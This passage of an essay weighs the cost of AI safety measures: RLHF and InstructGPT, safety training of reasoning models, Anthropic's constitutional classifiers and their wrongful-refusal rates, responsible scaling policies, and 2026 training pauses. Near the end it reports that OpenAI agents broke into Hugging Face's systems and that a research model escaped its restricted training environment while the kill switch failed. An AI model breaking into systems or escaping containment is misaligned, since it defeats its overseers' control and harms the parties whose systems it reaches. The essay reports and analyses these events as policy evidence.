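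### MIRI's turn to seeking a halt

From 2017 MIRI also looked for new foundations for AI that would be transparent from the start and could replace gradient descent. At the end of 2020 Soares reported that progress had been limited and that senior staff had become more pessimistic. This left developers without the principled alternative that MIRI had hoped to give them, though it doesn't show that learned systems can be aligned.

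In 2023 MIRI turned to policy and public communication. Its main policy aim became an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people. It continued some alignment research, but had become more doubtful that the work would succeed in time. In 2025 its governance researchers compared four courses the world might take, and judged that all but a halt carried an unacceptable risk of catastrophe.

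By 2025 MIRI had largely accepted Christiano's view of what AGI might be made from. That year it wrote in *The Problem*, its introduction to AI as an extinction threat, that AI that can do anything a person can now seems within reach because of recent progress in machine learning. But it was no more hopeful about aligning such a system. Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that if developers use anything remotely like modern methods and today's understanding, "building it anytime soon would be a death sentence".

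## What AI developers have adopted and what it cost them

Christiano hoped that developers would adopt alignment techniques if researchers made them competitive enough. The best-known technique they have adopted is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on a reward learned from people's judgements of its outputs. Christiano helped invent it at OpenAI in 2017.

### RLHF and InstructGPT

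Researchers first used RLHF on simulated robots and Atari games. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, including Christiano, applied it to GPT-3 in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) and called the result InstructGPT.

OpenAI hired 40 contractors, who wrote good answers to some of about 13,000 prompts, and trained GPT-3 to imitate such answers. The contractors also ranked different outputs for the same prompt, and OpenAI trained a separate reward model to predict which output they would prefer. OpenAI then used reinforcement learning to adjust the language model so that its answers scored well with the reward model.

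The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. They also preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. On tasks that called for using only the supplied text, InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

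The training also lowered scores on public tests of reading comprehension, common sense and French-to-English translation, which the team called an alignment tax. They reduced it by mixing in further training on the kind of text GPT-3 had originally learned from. This made the drops smaller on every test and put InstructGPT ahead of GPT-3 on one of them, HellaSwag, without much effect on the contractors' preferences. InstructGPT still trailed GPT-3 on translation and two reading tests.

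Training the final model took another 60 petaflop/s-days, about 1.6% of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3. (One petaflop/s-day is a day's work for a machine doing 10¹⁵ calculations a second.) This overhead is small, but a single ratio can't show whether it is sublinear.

### Why RLHF spread

Ouyang and colleagues wrote that "any technique with a high tax might not see adoption," and considered their results good news for RLHF. By 2023, RLHF was part of how OpenAI trained GPT-4 and Anthropic trained Claude, as one would expect from Christiano's argument.

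But customers also liked the product better. People sometimes call this a negative alignment tax, meaning that the aligned system is worth more than the unaligned one even without counting the safety benefit. A developer with no interest in alignment would adopt such a technique, so RLHF's success is weak evidence about whether developers would accept even a small cost for safety that their customers never notice.

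It also helped that the inventors worked at the company that would use the technique. Christiano's team at OpenAI developed RLHF for language models until it seemed ready for production, and some of its members then started putting it into products. OpenAI might have taken longer to adopt an outside idea that required equally few resources.

In a comment under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, his 2023 defence of that work, Christiano said he was "pretty skeptical that no one else would do RLHF". He thought the team behind ChatGPT would have done it or something equally good, and that if developers had not used RLHF, it would most likely have been because cruder methods worked just as well. If he is right, employing RLHF's inventors affected when developers adopted it more than whether they did.

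Competition rewards developers for fixing alignment failures that customers can see, since people want AI that does what they ask. Christiano acknowledged that RLHF produces models that avoid behaviour that looks bad, and that some bad behaviour looks fine. The party planner in his example would have sold well because it learned to please the user, whether or not the party was good.

### Whether RLHF hastened dangerous AI

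RLHF may have brought dangerous AI closer by making AI more useful. A commenter on Christiano's defence of RLHF argued that it was nearly the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. The commenter also argued that ChatGPT started a race between Google and Microsoft and had about the same effect as an extra $10 billion of investment in AI capabilities.

Christiano replied that training on good example dialogues would have had a very similar effect. He gave more credit to ChatGPT's conversational design and to how easy it was to try. People had also failed to notice how much language models had improved, and he expected them to find out by the release of GPT-4. He made a "wild" guess that his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

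The InstructGPT results partly support the commenter. About 73% of the time, the contractors preferred InstructGPT to a baseline that had learned only from demonstrations, so the reinforcement learning made a noticeable difference. The results don't show that it was worth $10 billion, or that Christiano was wrong to say somebody would have done it anyway.

Christiano also argued that holding RLHF back could have made progress more abrupt, because people would have underestimated AI for longer, then invested faster once they realised their mistake. He added that more ambitious alignment proposals also train a model on expensive human judgements, so researchers had to get the basic version working first. Both arguments depend on researchers using the time well. The dispute makes it harder to count RLHF as a success for cheap safety, because the more it helped sales, the stronger the case that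 it also sped up the AI race.

### What other safety measures have cost

More recent studies have measured performance losses ranging from severe to almost none. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They took an open 32-billion-parameter model that had already been trained to reason, and trained it on 1,000 examples of harmful questions with safe responses. One set, DirectRefusal, paired each question with a short fixed thought and a refusal, while the other, SafeChain, contained long chains of reasoning.

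| Model | Average accuracy on three reasoning tests | Harmful answers to harmful questions |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then trained on DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| Then trained on SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers, but it left the model less accurate than it was before reasoning training. SafeChain lowered accuracy by about 7 points, and the model still gave harmful answers nearly twice as often as it had before reasoning training. On another model, SafeChain lowered accuracy on one test by 8 points and didn't reduce harmful answers. The safety training took only 10 to 15 minutes on eight processors, so almost all of the tax was lost performance.

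Huang and colleagues got this severe result with a crude method. They did the safety training last, without mixing in reasoning problems as the InstructGPT team had mixed in ordinary text. Other researchers have since tried to reduce the loss of reasoning ability. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists several attempts, including one that freezes the parameters most important for reasoning during safety training. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), the methods it covers helped but left a slight loss. Researchers were still working on the problem in November 2026, when *SAVeR²* (2026) proposed training on examples of moderate difficulty, with rewards that a program can check.

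Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are a better test of what a developer will pay for. These separate models monitor conversations and block help with, for example, chemical weapons. Most customers get nothing from them except a higher bill and an occasional wrongful refusal, so a developer can't justify them as a product improvement. They protect against misuse but don't make the underlying model aligned in Christiano's sense.

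According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version of the classifiers added 23.7% to computing costs and raised refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) wrote that drawbacks like these had "limited the deployment viability" of the system.

Their first improvement was a classifier that read each answer together with the question. It was harder to fool but used about 50% more compute than the old pair. They then added a first check that used less compute and sent only suspicious conversations to the new classifier. Later they replaced that check with a probe, a simple calculation on numbers the main model produces anyway. The finished system used less than a fortieth as much compute as the new classifier alone. Starting from the old pair's 23.7% overhead, that is roughly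 23.7 × 1.5 ÷ 40, or 0.9%, which matches Anthropic's figure of about 1%. The refusal rate on harmless requests fell to 0.05%.

The extra cost on $1 million of computing fell from $237,000 to about $10,000 in roughly a year. This supports Christiano's preference for reducing the tax over persuading people to pay it. It also supports his warning that nobody can tell in advance how large a tax will be, since the first version gave little sign that a much better one could cost so little.

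### Promises that cost little at first

AI developers adopted responsible scaling policies even though the policies did not improve their products. These policies promise stronger safeguards once a developer's models reach certain levels of capability. The idea came from outside the companies that adopted it, at ARC Evals, which was then part of Christiano's organization, ARC, and is now the independent evaluator METR. Christiano publicly supported the policies in 2023.

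Anthropic published the first responsible scaling policy in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union later drew on them.

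This weakens the idea that safety measures have to be invented inside the labs. It is weaker evidence that developers will make sacrifices for safety, because a company gives up very little when it promises to pause later. How companies act when a model gets near the threshold will be better evidence.

Anthropic passed the first such test in May 2025, when it activated the safeguards for its third level, including classifiers. It did not wait for rivals or for the more efficient classifier design, and it later said that it had acted alone and "at reasonable costs". But in February 2026, before reaching the higher levels, it withdrew the promise to pause.

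Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons in *Responsible Scaling Policy: Version 3.0*. The thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them didn't prove that the risk was high. Laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available before they finished. Governments had done less than Anthropic hoped. One company might also be unable to provide some of the safeguards for higher levels, such as protection against the most capable state hackers, which the research institute RAND judged "currently not possible".

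Anthropic decided to separate what it would do regardless of what its rivals did from what it thought the whole industry should do. It could instead have kept its promise on paper by defining the higher levels so that they were easy to meet. Its new safety goals are public, and it says it will grade its own progress towards them, but they are not hard commitments.

Anthropic also cited competition as a reason. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). Christiano makes almost the same argument about careful developers acting alone. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

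The argument is also convenient for a company that wants to keep developing AI. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by thezvi, reports that many outside observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some concluded no lab's safety promises were worth anything. Even if Anthropic's reasons were sincere, the episode shows how little a voluntary promise binds a company once keeping it looks like a disadvantage.

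### The pauses of 2026

Six months later OpenAI paused AI training, which Anthropic had decided not to promise to do. OpenAI had preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity risk in its Preparedness Framework. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI had committed in that framework to pausing development at this level, and had never before paused development for safety reasons. Its agents had also recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, though OpenAI said the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to that.

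OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It did so without an agreement from its main rival, Anthropic. Only days earlier, Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were good enough that it didn't need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

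The pause did no obvious commercial harm. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that OpenAI had launched Astra by 11 September and that demand was so heavy the company temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan.

OpenAI paused again after a research model got out of a restricted training environment on 20 September through a gap in its internet filtering. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the kill switch failed. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

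In November Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model's weights against theft and improve its alignment. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes him calling this "very substantial" in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be nearly half of a three-month lead.

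These cases contradict the crude version of Christiano's argument, in which competition stops anyone from accepting a disadvantage alone. They fit the more careful version, since each delay happened once and lasted a few weeks. By contrast, the promise Anthropic refused to keep was open-ended and could have stopped its work for as long as a safeguard was unavailable.

Self-interest also explains part of the restraint. A company suffers directly if its model escapes or its weights are stolen, so it has its own reasons to fix its security. The pauses are therefore poor evidence that a developer would give up as much to prevent harm that fell mostly on other people.

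### Asking for rules that bind everyone

Some people conclude that optional safety research can do harm by slowing only the labs careful enough to do it. If a lab assigns a tenth of its researchers to work that never improves a product, its less careful rivals gain ground. This is a real disadvantage when the results stay inside the lab or are expensive to use. It matters less if the lab publishes a technique that others can adopt at little expense, because the whole industry can then benefit from research done once.

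Amodei relies on the second possibility. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top", in which a company shows that a responsible practice is feasible and market forces push others to copy it. In recruitment, for example, Amodei asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. He says that after a few such messages, those companies almost always take an interest in the practice. This can work for practices that applicants care about and can observe. Amodei accepts that competition also discourages responsible practices, and he no longer relies only on setting an example.

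He proposed legislation that would require all frontier developers to undergo risk assessments, testing and audits, place evaluators inside the companies, limit the speed of AI-driven AI research, and regulate the pace of frontier development. He still rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

Amodei would accept a much longer wait if rivals had to do the same. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model for research on improving later ones. He suggested that the law require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next. The triggers differ somewhat, but the wait Anthropic has adopted alone is about a sixth to a quarter as long.

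OpenAI similarly called for pacing in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, through joint action by the labs and government measures that change their incentives. Altman had already discussed a coordinated voluntary pause with his staff in September, though Siddiqui noted that rivals might find it hard to agree. Support from the leading labs has not made rules easy to obtain. According to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026), Amodei's proposals had met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic" by December.
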